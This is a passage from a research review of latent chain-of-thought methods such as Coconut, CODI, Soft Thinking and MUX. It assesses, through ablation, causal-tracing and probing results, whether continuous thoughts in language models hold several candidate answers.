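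The usual settings for Soft Thinking make amplification more likely. Applying a temperature of 0.6 before mixing raises *L* by two thirds, so a coupling of 1.2 is enough to reach the threshold. A higher temperature would weaken the amplification, but only by moving the blend towards the range where differences fade.

The formula also leaves out attention, which gives later steps another way to access the original mixture. It describes only what the feedback vector carries forward, and the whole model may retain more.

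### Mixtures of many tokens

Soft Thinking mixes as many as 30 tokens at a time. Backour describes a mixture of *K* tokens by *K* − 1 log-ratios, each comparing one token's weight with the last token's. Backour also considers a corrector that would adjust the weights before each step so that they come out unchanged. How much adjustment they need depends on the context, so the corrector needs some information about it, say *m* numbers.

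By the theorem, *m* must be at least the number of independent directions in which small changes in the context can shift the resulting weights. If the context can shift them in every direction, *m* must be at least *K* − 1. This holds even if the corrector only has to keep one particular blend steady. With red, green and blue, one change in the context might raise red relative to blue, and another might raise green relative to blue. A corrector that receives a single number cannot cancel both shifts independently.

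This rules out a fixed temperature or a constant reweighting as a complete solution whenever the context affects the weights. It is less of an obstacle to a trained corrector, because thirty tokens would require at most 29 numbers under this bound, and a language model computes thousands from the context at every layer. Backour did not measure how many directions the context affects in practice. Keeping the weights unchanged is also a stricter goal than reasoning requires, because a useful search has to lower the weight of a branch once it proves to be a dead end.

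### One identity for each input

The effect of training suggests an explanation, though these experiments did not establish it. During pretraining, every input vector is the embedding of exactly one token, so a network can do well by learning programs that identify the token and then retrieve what follows from it, such as the colour of blood. Training does not penalise an abrupt switch between treating an input as "blood" and treating it as "grass", because no training input lies between the two embeddings. Such programs would treat a blend as whichever token it most resembles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues similarly propose that next-token training separates token identities and that the model projects a blend onto the nearest one.

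The network may respond to groups of related tokens rather than only to individual ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which any word of type M precedes any word of type N, and any P precedes any Q. They then fed in points on the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. In the smallest network, the prediction changed smoothly from N to Q early in training, and the boundary between the two became stronger as training continued, so points that matched no word still acted as members of a category. The nearly linear responses that Janiak and colleagues found for similar prompts are also consistent with regions that cover many related inputs.

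With much longer training, however, the largest of these toy networks memorised its training data. Eventually even the centre of the M category stopped leading to N, although real M words still usually did. The network had no sensible response to points it had never seen, rather than assigning a blend to the nearest identity. Something similar could be part of why plain averages of several tokens damage large models.

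Marro and colleagues found evidence against the strict version of the one-identity account. When they asked several models to repeat a word that was a blend of "apples" and "bananas", the answers never favoured an unrelated word, which fits the account. But some of the same models named green as the blend's most common colour, whereas a model that had settled on one fruit should answer as it does for that fruit. A direct test would be to vary the mixing weight of two words, such as "lava" and "fridge", and ask about both temperature and colour. If the network first settles on an identity, both answers should switch at the same weight. Switching at different weights would mean that each learned program has its own boundary.

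Most of the evidence for collapse comes from questions with one-word answers and mixtures of two components chosen for opposite properties. Backour placed each mixture in an otherwise ordinary prompt and closed the model's reasoning before it answered. In real Soft Thinking runs, many mixtures follow one another and the alternatives often differ only in wording, so the preservation scores do not predict how much accuracy a model loses. The recursion also does not apply to Coconut, which feeds back its hidden state without passing it through the softmax. This removes one cause of collapse but not the tendencies the network learned in pretraining.

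## Whether fine-tuned models use their continuous thoughts

Training with Coconut or CODI could overcome habits learned in pretraining, because it adjusts the network to its own continuous thoughts. The trained model is searching only if it weighs several candidates together. Decoding a candidate from a thought would not show this, and neither would showing that the thought affects the answer. A thought that holds one number, such as an intermediate product, could decide the answer even if the model had no alternative to weigh it against. Coconut's original probe tested at most whether candidates can be decoded.

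### ProsQA without the thoughts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to train GPT-2 and three models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models, on ProsQA. At test time they removed the continuous thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers the model gave a higher probability. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
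| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest loss was 1.0 point, and guessing would give about 50%, so these models can answer almost as well from the question alone. Each model was trained only once, but similar results across four separately trained models make a chance result unlikely.

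Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also applied the output head to the hidden state at each reasoning position. In a model that wrote its steps, the next correct category had most of the probability at first, and the final answer did at the last step. In Coconut, the final answer was the most probable from the first position onward. In the puzzle about Tom, "lempus" would be the most probable at every position, instead of only after "terpus" and "brimpus". On ProntoQA, the older true-or-false puzzles, the model already gave the correct label about 93% of the probability before its first thought.

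They infer that the model learned a shortcut in which it works out the answer in one forward pass over the question, then copies it through the thoughts. Coconut's training allows this because the last stage of the curriculum rewards only the correct answer. The experiments do not show how the model finds the answer so quickly. It might exploit a regularity in how the puzzles were built, or follow several links at once within its 12 or more layers. The removal test is therefore evidence against a search through continuous thoughts, but not against a search inside a single forward pass.

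The original probe, in which a Coconut model spread its probability over several categories after one thought, doesn't rule out the shortcut. That probe made the model write out the next link, and a model can spread its probability over several links even if it already has the answer.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that the thoughts may still matter for some puzzles. Coconut solved 17 of 500 test puzzles only with its thoughts, and the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability in those thoughts. To rule out chance, the 17 would have to be compared with the number of puzzles that the model solved only without its thoughts.

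### Placeholders instead of feedback

If feedback produces the search-like pattern, the pattern should disappear in a model without feedback. Aswal and colleagues trained such a model with Coconut's curriculum, but replaced the thoughts with learned placeholder tokens, like the pause tokens in Hao and colleagues' accuracy comparison. They then repeated the search probe on this model, using the whole ProsQA test set.

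With more thoughts, Coconut gave more probability to categories that lead to the target, and its entropy fell, as the search account predicts, but the placeholder model showed the same pattern. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, the placeholder model arguably showed the pattern more clearly than Coconut. Changing the curriculum could reverse the pattern. When they trained another GPT-2 model with feedback but mixed in examples from other stages 30% of the time, it gave the candidates less probability at greater depths.

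Feedback is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for the pattern. The placeholder model might still do some searching, since its positions can exchange information through attention. However, most of the probability that went to candidates was on those that lead to the target, whereas in a search in progress, some should also be on candidates that turn out to be wrong.

The intermediate results that researchers can decode from CODI's thoughts are also a poor guide to how a model reaches its answer. On GSM8K, the placeholder version of GPT-2 produced decodable intermediate results more often than CODI did, but it solved 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. In every model, the match between a thought's position and the corresponding step of the solution also weakened sharply after the first steps.

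### Why arithmetic gives a different result

Removing the thoughts does far more damage on arithmetic. The table shows the accuracy that Aswal and colleagues measured, in percent.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-2, placeholders | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
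| Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut | 99.6 | 99.6 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 99.8 | 99.8 | 44.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, placeholders | 99.8 | 99.8 | 26.8 | 3.9 |

So the ProsQA results don't show that fine-tuned models ignore their thoughts in general. But the losses from removing positions overstate how much the content of the thoughts matters. The Llama placeholder model lost 22.9 points, slightly more than Coconut, even though its placeholders contained no information about the problem. Removing positions also removes the computation the network does there, and it leaves the model with an input format it may never have seen in training. Comparing the intact models gives a better idea of what feedback adds. Coconut beat the placeholders by 9.3 points with GPT-2 and 6.4 with Llama.

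The GPT-2 model trained with the mixed curriculum scored 39.1% without its continuous thoughts, up from 30.8% with them. It had also trained on examples with every step written out, so it probably went back to writing out its solutions. This was close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached with ordinary written reasoning.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added random noise to the continuous thoughts just before the model answered. The noise vectors were typically more than 100 times as long as the thoughts, so they destroyed the thoughts' content but left their positions in place. With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.57% to 27.45% and Coconut's from 36.97% to 20.61%. On ProsQA, neither lost more than 0.4 points. CODI's remaining accuracy on GSM8K is close to the 28.8% that Wei and colleagues measured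 for the same model trained to answer directly, so about half of CODI's correct answers there seem to need no intermediate reasoning.

Cui and colleagues also added this noise to the last token of written reasoning, which reduced accuracy to almost zero on both tasks. They take the contrast as a sign that latent methods rely on shortcuts. But written reasoning scored only 0.4% on ProsQA, far below guessing. The noise must have kept the model from producing a valid answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the written steps mattered.

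### Causal tracing

Causal tracing tests what the thoughts contribute without removing anything. Suppose the answer to one problem is 18 and the answer to another is 30. Aswal and colleagues run the model on the first problem and save its hidden states. They then run it on the second problem twice, once normally and once with some of the saved states inserted, such as those at the thought positions. If the model answers 18 with the states inserted, they carry enough information to override the second problem.

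They measure this as

recovery = 1 − KL(patched)/KL(corrupted),

where KL(corrupted) is the divergence between the model's predictions on the first problem and on the second, averaged over the answer, and KL(patched) is the divergence that remains after the insertion. If the divergence falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. A value of 1 means that the original predictions have fully returned, and a negative value means that the insertion made things worse.

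On ProsQA, inserting the GPT-2 models' hidden states at the question tokens recovered the answer well, but inserting their thoughts did not recover it at all. On GSM8K, inserting all the thoughts together recovered the answer best for both Coconut and CODI, although inserting single thoughts had small effects. This is good evidence that the thoughts affect GPT-2's answers to arithmetic problems.

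In Llama-3.2-1B, only CODI's thoughts had a strong effect. Coconut's thoughts recovered almost nothing on GSM8K, even though removing them had lowered the score by 21.1 points, and the same was true of the placeholders. Llama trained with Coconut apparently depends more on the extra positions than on any information they carry from one step to the next.

Aswal and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how strong a thought's influence is instead of classifying it as used or unused, because even a thought the model can do without may have some effect. To look for weak effects, they identified the directions in each thought to which the model's training loss was most sensitive. They then removed the thought's component along those directions, or multiplied it by up to 100.

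On arithmetic, removing these directions lowered accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing these directions had no effect, but strongly amplifying them changed the GPT-2 Coconut model's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did.

A graded measure suits arithmetic, where removing the positions lowered the scores of the GPT-2 models in the table by 5 to 28 points. It is less convincing for ProsQA. Multiplying part of a thought by a large factor shows that the thought can change an answer, but not that it does so in normal use, and Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that such interventions can push a model into states it would never otherwise reach.

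### The influence of single thoughts

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested Coconut and CODI on models of up to 4 billion parameters by replacing one of six thoughts with zeros and letting the model compute the rest from there. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it usually changed fewer than 10%. Thoughts in the middle often mattered more than the others, and stronger models were less sensitive overall.

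Li and colleagues also measured how zeroing one thought changed the predictions they could read out at each later one. In written reasoning, a step mainly affected the next one. In latent reasoning, many effects skipped intermediate steps, and in Coconut they often went from an early thought straight to the last. A breadth-first search should work more like a chain, since each set of reached nodes comes from the one before. But attention gives every later position direct access to the early thoughts, so skipping does not rule out a search that uses both the chain and this direct access.

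Their early-stopping test is harder to interpret. They made the model answer after each thought and counted a question as solved from the first correct answer onward, even if a later answer was wrong. On GSM8K this count often kept rising up to the sixth thought, while on CommonsenseQA it levelled off within a few thoughts. The count cannot fall, and each extra thought gives the model another chance to be right by luck.

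### Thoughts from another question

If a thought holds reasoning about one question, giving it to the model with a different question should cause errors. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 60.9% normally and 61.0% with thoughts from other questions. Swapping written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, but the changes helped nearly as often as they hurt.

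Zhang, Tang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are placeholders. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion for Coconut in general, because they trained these models on ProntoQA, which didn't teach them to put reasoning about exam questions into their thoughts. Swapped written reasoning may also explicitly name the wrong option, which makes it unusually disruptive.

They also use "shortcut" to mean reliance on a misleading cue in the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and gave each question an extra passage related to the correct answer. The model then scored nearly 100% with such passages, 13% without them, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained on written reasoning might have learned to rely on the same cue. The first epoch used only written reasoning and produced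 fewer of these errors, but the later increase could be due to further training rather than continuous thoughts.

*The Weight of Silence* gives a more controlled test because it trained its model on chess with the same continuous thoughts the model later used. It first trained Qwen3-14B to analyse chess positions with four continuous thoughts, then used reinforcement learning to reward good legal moves. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 test positions.

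| Content of the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed average of thoughts from other boards | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The model played as many legal moves with a fixed vector or random vectors as with its own thoughts, which hardly varied, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between different boards. Its play collapsed when zeros replaced the thoughts, even though zeros carry no less information about the board than the fixed vector does, so relying on a single kind of intervention can be misleading. Li and colleagues also used zeros, so their results should be read with caution, although they tried other replacements on one CODI model and found similar differences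 between steps.

However, this chess model was a poor candidate for search. It still wrote three of the five parts of its analysis in words, so it could reason in those parts. Its moves matched the chess engine's first choice only about 10% of the time, roughly the rate for random legal moves. The results also come from a single training run.

The same paper describes opposing evidence from Switch, a latent reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On problems that Switch had solved using latent steps, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when zeros replaced the latent thoughts, by 19.0 points when the model skipped the latent steps, and by 9.5 points when random vectors of matching length replaced the thoughts. Its developers conclude that the latent steps contribute to the model's answers. Because they tested only solved problems, accuracy could not rise, so the 9.5-point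 drop may exaggerate the role of content. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), as Aswal and colleagues summarise it, likewise finds that early thoughts are causal hubs that researchers can steer. Both results suggest that thoughts can affect answers, but neither shows that a model compares alternatives.

### Several candidates at once

Cui and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model weighs candidates. They first retrained GPT-2 with a modified Coconut curriculum that kept examples from earlier stages. When given fewer thoughts than usual, the original model often skipped the remaining steps and answered, whereas the new one wrote them out. The new model also scored higher on GSM8K, 41.06% versus 34.09%.

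They then let the model do the first few steps of each problem in continuous thoughts and sampled the rest of the solution 100 times. For comparison, they had a model write the first few steps greedily and sampled the rest in the same way.

| | 1 early step | 3 early steps | 5 early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps, after thoughts | 18.75 | 20.00 | 15.84 |
| Different next steps, after text | 3.68 | 2.73 | 1.27 |
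| Correct at least once in 100, after thoughts (%) | 82.34 | 75.74 | 69.07 |
| Correct at least once in 100, after text (%) | 62.17 | 48.30 | 44.05 |
| Correct by majority vote, after thoughts (%) | 44.20 | 39.95 | 39.42 |
| Correct by majority vote, after text (%) | 44.12 | 42.71 | 43.59 |

Continuous thoughts leave more possibilities open than written steps decoded greedily. But a grade-school problem rarely has 19 sensible next steps, so many of these possibilities must be mistakes. More varied guesses also make it more likely that at least one of 100 is right.

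Cui and colleagues argue that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating candidates, and that the later decline shows hidden pruning. Pruning could still fit the search interpretation, since Hao and colleagues also claim that later thoughts drop unpromising branches. The loss of correct answers is harder to explain as search. Between one thought and five, the share of problems with at least one correct answer fell by 13 points, and majority voting became less accurate. If the model were weighing its candidates well, it would drop mostly wrong ones, and the vote would improve.

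A fair objection to this experiment is that grade-school arithmetic offers little to search. But ProsQA does offer competing branches, and it is the task on which fine-tuned models do not need their continuous thoughts.

Li and colleagues tested whether continuous thoughts hold competing answers to questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They kept the questions to which a model gave both answers over repeated runs, and scored each thought by the probability of the less likely answer, which is at most 0.5. Scores based on the model's answer probabilities were low from the first thought, so its output already favoured one answer. Scores from a separate probe of the thoughts were higher and dropped only at the last thought. They conclude that the thoughts keep both answers available after the output has begun to favour one.

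But a probe that has learned nothing also gives each answer a probability of 50%, which produces the highest possible score. Coconut also normally generates the same thoughts every time it runs on a given question. If randomness enters only when the model writes its answer, identical thoughts lead to "yes" in some runs and "no" in others, so the probe can't predict the answer with certainty, whatever the thoughts contain.

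## Which kinds of training produce thoughts that hold several candidates

Frozen models mostly continue from the token with the largest weight in a mixture, and models fine-tuned with Coconut solve ProsQA about as well without continuous thoughts. The clearest evidence of thoughts that hold several candidates comes from small networks that were never trained on ordinary language.

### Models trained from scratch

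Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. They passed each thought through the output head and compared the probabilities of the correct next node, the wrong neighbours (nodes linked to the current one that do not lead to the answer) and the final answer. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer had dominated from the start. In one of the new models, which had two layers, the correct next node was the most probable at intermediate steps, but the wrong neighbours kept a substantial share of the probability. In the puzzle about Tom, this model's first thought would give "terpus" the most probability and "dumpus" a smaller share.

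The two-layer model also needed its thoughts. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% when the researchers removed them.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues had changed the training objective as well as the starting weights. The original Coconut curriculum starts from complete written solutions. In the new version, the model only has to name the node at step *i* after *i* thoughts, which amounts to minimising

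−log P(node *i* | question, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ).

It never trains on a whole written solution. A model that worked out the final answer at once and copied it through its thoughts would do badly at the earlier steps, so this objective discourages the shortcut the fine-tuned models learned.

The objective probably also explains why accuracy without thoughts fell so far below 50%, the expected score for guessing between the two options. Without thoughts, the model may output a node near the start of the path instead of either option. The drop therefore shows that the model relies on the thought positions, but its size exaggerates how much information the thoughts carry. Inserting thoughts from another puzzle would test their content more directly.

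The spread over neighbours could also reflect uncertainty about which one is correct, as in Coconut's original probe. That objection is weaker here because Zhu and colleagues found that a small trained model attends to the links leaving the nodes already reached.

In other runs, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained the model on complete written solutions before introducing the thoughts. The probability became slightly more concentrated on the correct node, but some remained on the neighbours. They conclude that next-token training is not the only cause of collapse. However, the written solutions used the same 40 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of pretraining on ordinary text. The from-scratch and fine-tuned models differ in pretraining, objective and vocabulary. Fine-tuning the pretrained GPT-2 on the simplified puzzles with the new objective would help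 separate the effects of these differences.

### Width and depth

The proofs of parallel search require wide vectors but only a few layers. To compare the effects of width and depth, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the model size at about 15 million parameters and made the vectors narrower as they added layers. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Layers | Dimensions | With thoughts | Thoughts removed |
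|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

Each model in the table is both deeper and narrower than the one above it, so the table cannot show which change lowered the score. In other runs, a 12-layer model with 768 dimensions scored 91.2%, only 3.3 points below the two-layer model from the same set. Narrowing the 12-layer model to 320 dimensions lowered its score by about 19 points.

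Width evidently matters, but lack of storage space does not fully explain why. Forty tokens need only 40 perpendicular directions. The hand-built construction also copies each link's source and target into separate dimensions, which brings the total to about 120, plus some for positions. A vector of 320 dimensions should be wide enough, so training may need much more room than a hand-built solution. Storage is a more plausible limit in models with 64 dimensions or fewer, none of which scored above 68.3% at any depth or gained more than 2.9 points from the thoughts.

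The deep, narrow models mostly learned to answer without using their thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that extra depth does not cause such shortcuts, but the repeated runs in their appendix suggest that it does. At 768 dimensions, removing the thoughts lowered the two-layer models' scores by 65.1 points on average, and the drop was much smaller at 8 and 12 layers. In those deeper models, the final answer appeared early and the thoughts did not track the intermediate nodes. Even at four layers, one of three models scored 61.8% without thoughts.

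A deeper network can follow more links within one forward pass, so it relies less on passing candidates from one thought to the next. The result may therefore not transfer to pretrained language models, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers.

### Alternatives and successive tokens

A thought can have weight on several tokens without holding several candidates. After "Every dax is a", weight on both "wug" and "zug" would represent alternatives, because a written solution would have only one of them at that point. Weight on "5", "+" and "3" might instead represent three successive tokens from one calculation, all of which belong in the solution. The output head spreads probability over several tokens in both cases, so high entropy does not distinguish the two, but knowing how researchers built the training target often does.

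Gozeten and colleagues collect a set of alternative solutions and train the model to match how often each token occurs at a given step. If three of four solutions continue with "wug" and one with "zug", the target probabilities are 0.75 for "wug" and 0.25 for "zug". Most methods for pretrained language models instead compress successive tokens, even when their developers call the result superposition.

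*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a compressor to combine each pair of consecutive reasoning tokens into one input vector. In one version, the compressor is a learned matrix that maps the two embeddings to a vector of the usual size. The main network then predicts the next token, and a small one-layer module predicts the token after that. Training first adjusts the compressor until the network's hidden states after a combined vector resemble those after the two separate tokens. The second stage trains the whole system with the usual cross-entropy loss on every token.

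The model picks two definite tokens at each step, so the vector carries no alternatives. On MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 83.0% with ordinary reasoning and 72.4% when it always used pairs. It scored 81.0% when it used a pair only if the second token had a probability of at least 0.999. With that threshold, its correct solutions took an average of 335 steps instead of 539. Xiong, Garg and colleagues describe a similar design in *Reasoning in Superposition*. It uses about 40% fewer reasoning tokens with a small loss of accuracy.

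Yerram and colleagues take a plain average of the embeddings in each span of two, three or four tokens. Their method, C-MTP, trains the model to predict the tokens in the next span:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(*t* | question, *z*₁, …, *z*ᵢ₋₁),

where *t* runs over the tokens in span *i*. At test time the model samples the required number of tokens from one set of probabilities and averages their embeddings. With spans of two, an ideal model would give each token in the next span a probability of one half, though both belong to the same solution. The average also loses the order of the tokens, so "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" produce the same vector.

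Yerram and colleagues call this supervision direct because the written tokens define each thought. They call the supervision in Coconut and CODI indirect. On short equations, Llama-3.2-1B scored about the same with C-MTP pairs (53.3%) as with CODI (53.0%), but higher with written steps (61.9%).

Direct supervision transferred better to new kinds of problem. Yerram and colleagues found that over half of the standard training problems share just 100 underlying structures. When they withheld some structures from training and tested on them, C-MTP beat CODI by 42.9% to 27.1% on three-step problems and by 24.0% to 13.8% on four-step problems. CODI's usual scores on this data may therefore be partly due to having seen the same structures in training.

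They also gave C-MTP models a complete correct solution in compressed form and asked only for the answer. On solutions written as sentences, models given two, three and four tokens per vector reached 95%, 90% and 88% of the accuracy possible with uncompressed text. Pretrained models can evidently learn to read several tokens from one vector. Most of the errors arose when the models had to predict the next span themselves and then build on their mistakes. But the tokens in each vector all belonged to one solution, and reading them together is easier than following incompatible alternatives.

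### Targets that preserve order

A plain average loses order, but unequal weights can preserve it. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, train each thought to represent a span, such as one step of a calculation, through a weighted mixture of its tokens. If *w*ⱼ is the weight for position *j*, the target for a span of *S* tokens is

target = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ onehot(*r*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ,

where onehot(*r*ⱼ) is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of token *r*ⱼ. If each weight is half the one before, the span "2 + 2 =" has weights of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. The target then gives "2" a total of 10/15, "+" 4/15 and "=" 1/15. Only the positions with weights of 8/15 and 2/15 add up to 10/15, so the order is recoverable. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this works for every span of a given length exactly when no two different sets of positions have the same total weight.

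The loss on each thought is the KL divergence between the target and the probabilities that the output head computes from the thought. Training adds the usual loss on the answer and, optionally, a matching term like CODI's. The model still feeds back its hidden state, so the mixture is only a training target.

Suleymanzade and colleagues also prove that such mixtures can represent all the nodes that a breadth-first search has reached, and infer that parallel search can emerge from training on single solutions. The proof doesn't show whether training produces such a search. The weights are also ambiguous. A training target with 8/15 on "wug" and 4/15 on "zug" means "wug" followed by "zug", but in a search the same weights would mean two candidates with different amounts of support.

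MUX scored higher than other latent methods across 32 mathematics settings and outperformed both written and continuous reasoning on two search benchmarks. The search results are encouraging, but accuracy alone doesn't show that a thought held rival branches. Suleymanzade and colleagues also cite Cui and colleagues' earlier finding that step-level targets reduce shortcuts but may make it harder for a thought to hold diverse hypotheses. A target built from one solution doesn't reward the model for keeping others.

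Latent-SFT, Deng and colleagues' method, is harder to classify because a network learns to produce the training targets. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, reads a written solution with a placeholder after each segment. The output head converts each placeholder's hidden state into token probabilities, which serve as the weights in a mixture of token embeddings. Training adjusts both the encoder and the language model so that the model can reconstruct the later segments and the answer from the mixtures without seeing the earlier text.

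In the next phase, the model learns to generate the mixtures itself. The loss is the KL divergence between a noisy version of α and the model's predictions, plus the usual loss on the answer. Deng and colleagues add fresh Gumbel noise to the logarithms of α at every training step to prevent overfitting. They report that the model is more accurate than with written reasoning on six mathematics benchmarks and that its reasoning chains are 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter.

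They conclude that the mixtures hold several reasoning chains instead of one compressed chain. The way the targets are built gives little reason to expect this, since each target summarises a single written solution up to that point. The noise also spreads the weights by itself. If α gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the noisy targets average about 0.82 and 0.18, and the KL loss trains the model towards that average. Some of the extra weight on less likely tokens would therefore appear even if those tokens represented no alternative line of reasoning.

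### Training on several solutions

If continuous thoughts naturally held alternatives, training on several valid solutions to the same question should help. Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka (2026) tested this in *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, using 100,000 grade-school questions, each with two to five distinct solutions written by GPT-4.1. They also used multiplication of three matrices, where a model can start with either the left or the right pair. In the runs with several solutions, the model saw one randomly chosen solution per question in each pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on one solution and on several.

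| Model and task | Written: one | Written: several | Coconut: one | Coconut: several | CODI: one | CODI: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade school | 36.2 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2, grade school | 16.5 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three matrices | 97.2 | 95.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 18.9 |

Extra solutions helped written reasoning on the grade-school questions but never helped Coconut or CODI. Most of the latent methods' losses are too small to show that extra solutions harm them. The lack of any gain is more informative, because both models improved with the same solutions when they wrote out their steps.

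Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka blame averaging. When the same question appears with different solutions, CODI has to match a different teacher state each time, so it learns a compromise that may correspond to none of them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the hand-built search, a useful thought points in the same direction as an average of the reached nodes, so averaging does harm only if the network cannot use the result. The explanation also doesn't cover Coconut, which has no teacher state to match.

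Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, put the alternatives in separate runs instead of in one vector. They sampled ten solutions per training question from a model and kept the correct ones. They then turned each solution into a sequence of six vectors by dividing it into six chunks and taking a weighted average of each chunk's token embeddings, as in MUX.

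Their method, RDD, uses flow matching to learn to generate such sequences from random noise. If *z*₀ is noise and *z*₁ is a target sequence, the network sees the intermediate point

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *tz*₁

and learns to predict the direction *z*₁ − *z*₀. At test time it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in six steps to a complete sequence. A frozen language model then writes the answer. Each run therefore samples one latent solution, much as ordinary sampling produces one written solution.

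Kim and colleagues also retrained CODI on several solutions. The table gives GPT-2's averages, in percent, over three arithmetic benchmarks and three harder mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Arithmetic pass@1 | Arithmetic pass@512 | Harder pass@1 | Harder pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 36.3 | 63.2 | 4.2 | 40.0 |
| CODI, one solution | 29.0 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 28.4 |
| CODI, several solutions | 27.4 | 52.0 | 3.5 | 37.0 |
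| RDD, several solutions | 30.3 | 54.7 | 2.7 | 39.8 |

The rise from 28.4% to 37.0% qualifies the earlier finding that CODI gains nothing from extra solutions. But CODI's single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, so the extra solutions may only have made its answers more varied. RDD solved even fewer of the harder problems in one attempt. With 512 attempts per problem, some of the successes at these low accuracies are probably lucky guesses.

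Varying the latent solutions also added little. When Kim and colleagues generated one latent solution per question and reused it for all 512 answers, pass@512 was 54.0% on arithmetic and 38.5% on the harder problems. Generating a new one for each answer raised these scores by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, so most of the variety came from sampling the answer.

They also averaged the embeddings of two uncompressed solutions to the same question, chosen to have the same number of steps and tokens per step. A model that read the averaged embeddings answered 99.99% of 10,000 cases correctly, compared with 44.33% when the second solution belonged to a different question. This shows that a model can work with an average of two compatible solutions, but not that it followed both, since either one leads to the same answer.

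The gap between latent and written reasoning widened with a larger model and longer solutions. With SmolLM2-1.7B and solutions in full sentences, written reasoning solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 27.6% for MUX, 27.4% for CODI and 21.2% for RDD.

### An audit of trained thoughts

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid*, propose four common tests for latent reasoning methods. A thought should be able to replace written reasoning (causality), discard irrelevant input (minimality), differ when the answers differ (separability), and preserve the distribution of possible answers regardless of wording (stability). Three methods that need no training, including Soft Thinking, failed all four tests on five models and 23 reasoning tasks. CODI and SIM-CoT, tested with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, passed all but minimality.

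To test causality, Seddik and Fard replaced the written reasoning with thoughts and measured how far the model's predictions for the last tokens recovered. The thoughts from CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the effect of the written text, and more than random vectors or thoughts from another question did. This supports earlier evidence that CODI's thoughts carry useful content on arithmetic.

Stability is the property closest to superposition. It is defined as being able to recover from a thought how likely the model is to give each answer, but Seddik and Fard's test is much easier to pass. They sampled eight outputs per question, grouped them by meaning, and looked for a direction in the thoughts that separates questions with one group of answers from questions with more than one. Thoughts from CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, which predicts distributions over averaged token embeddings, all did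 better on this test than an embedding of the question.

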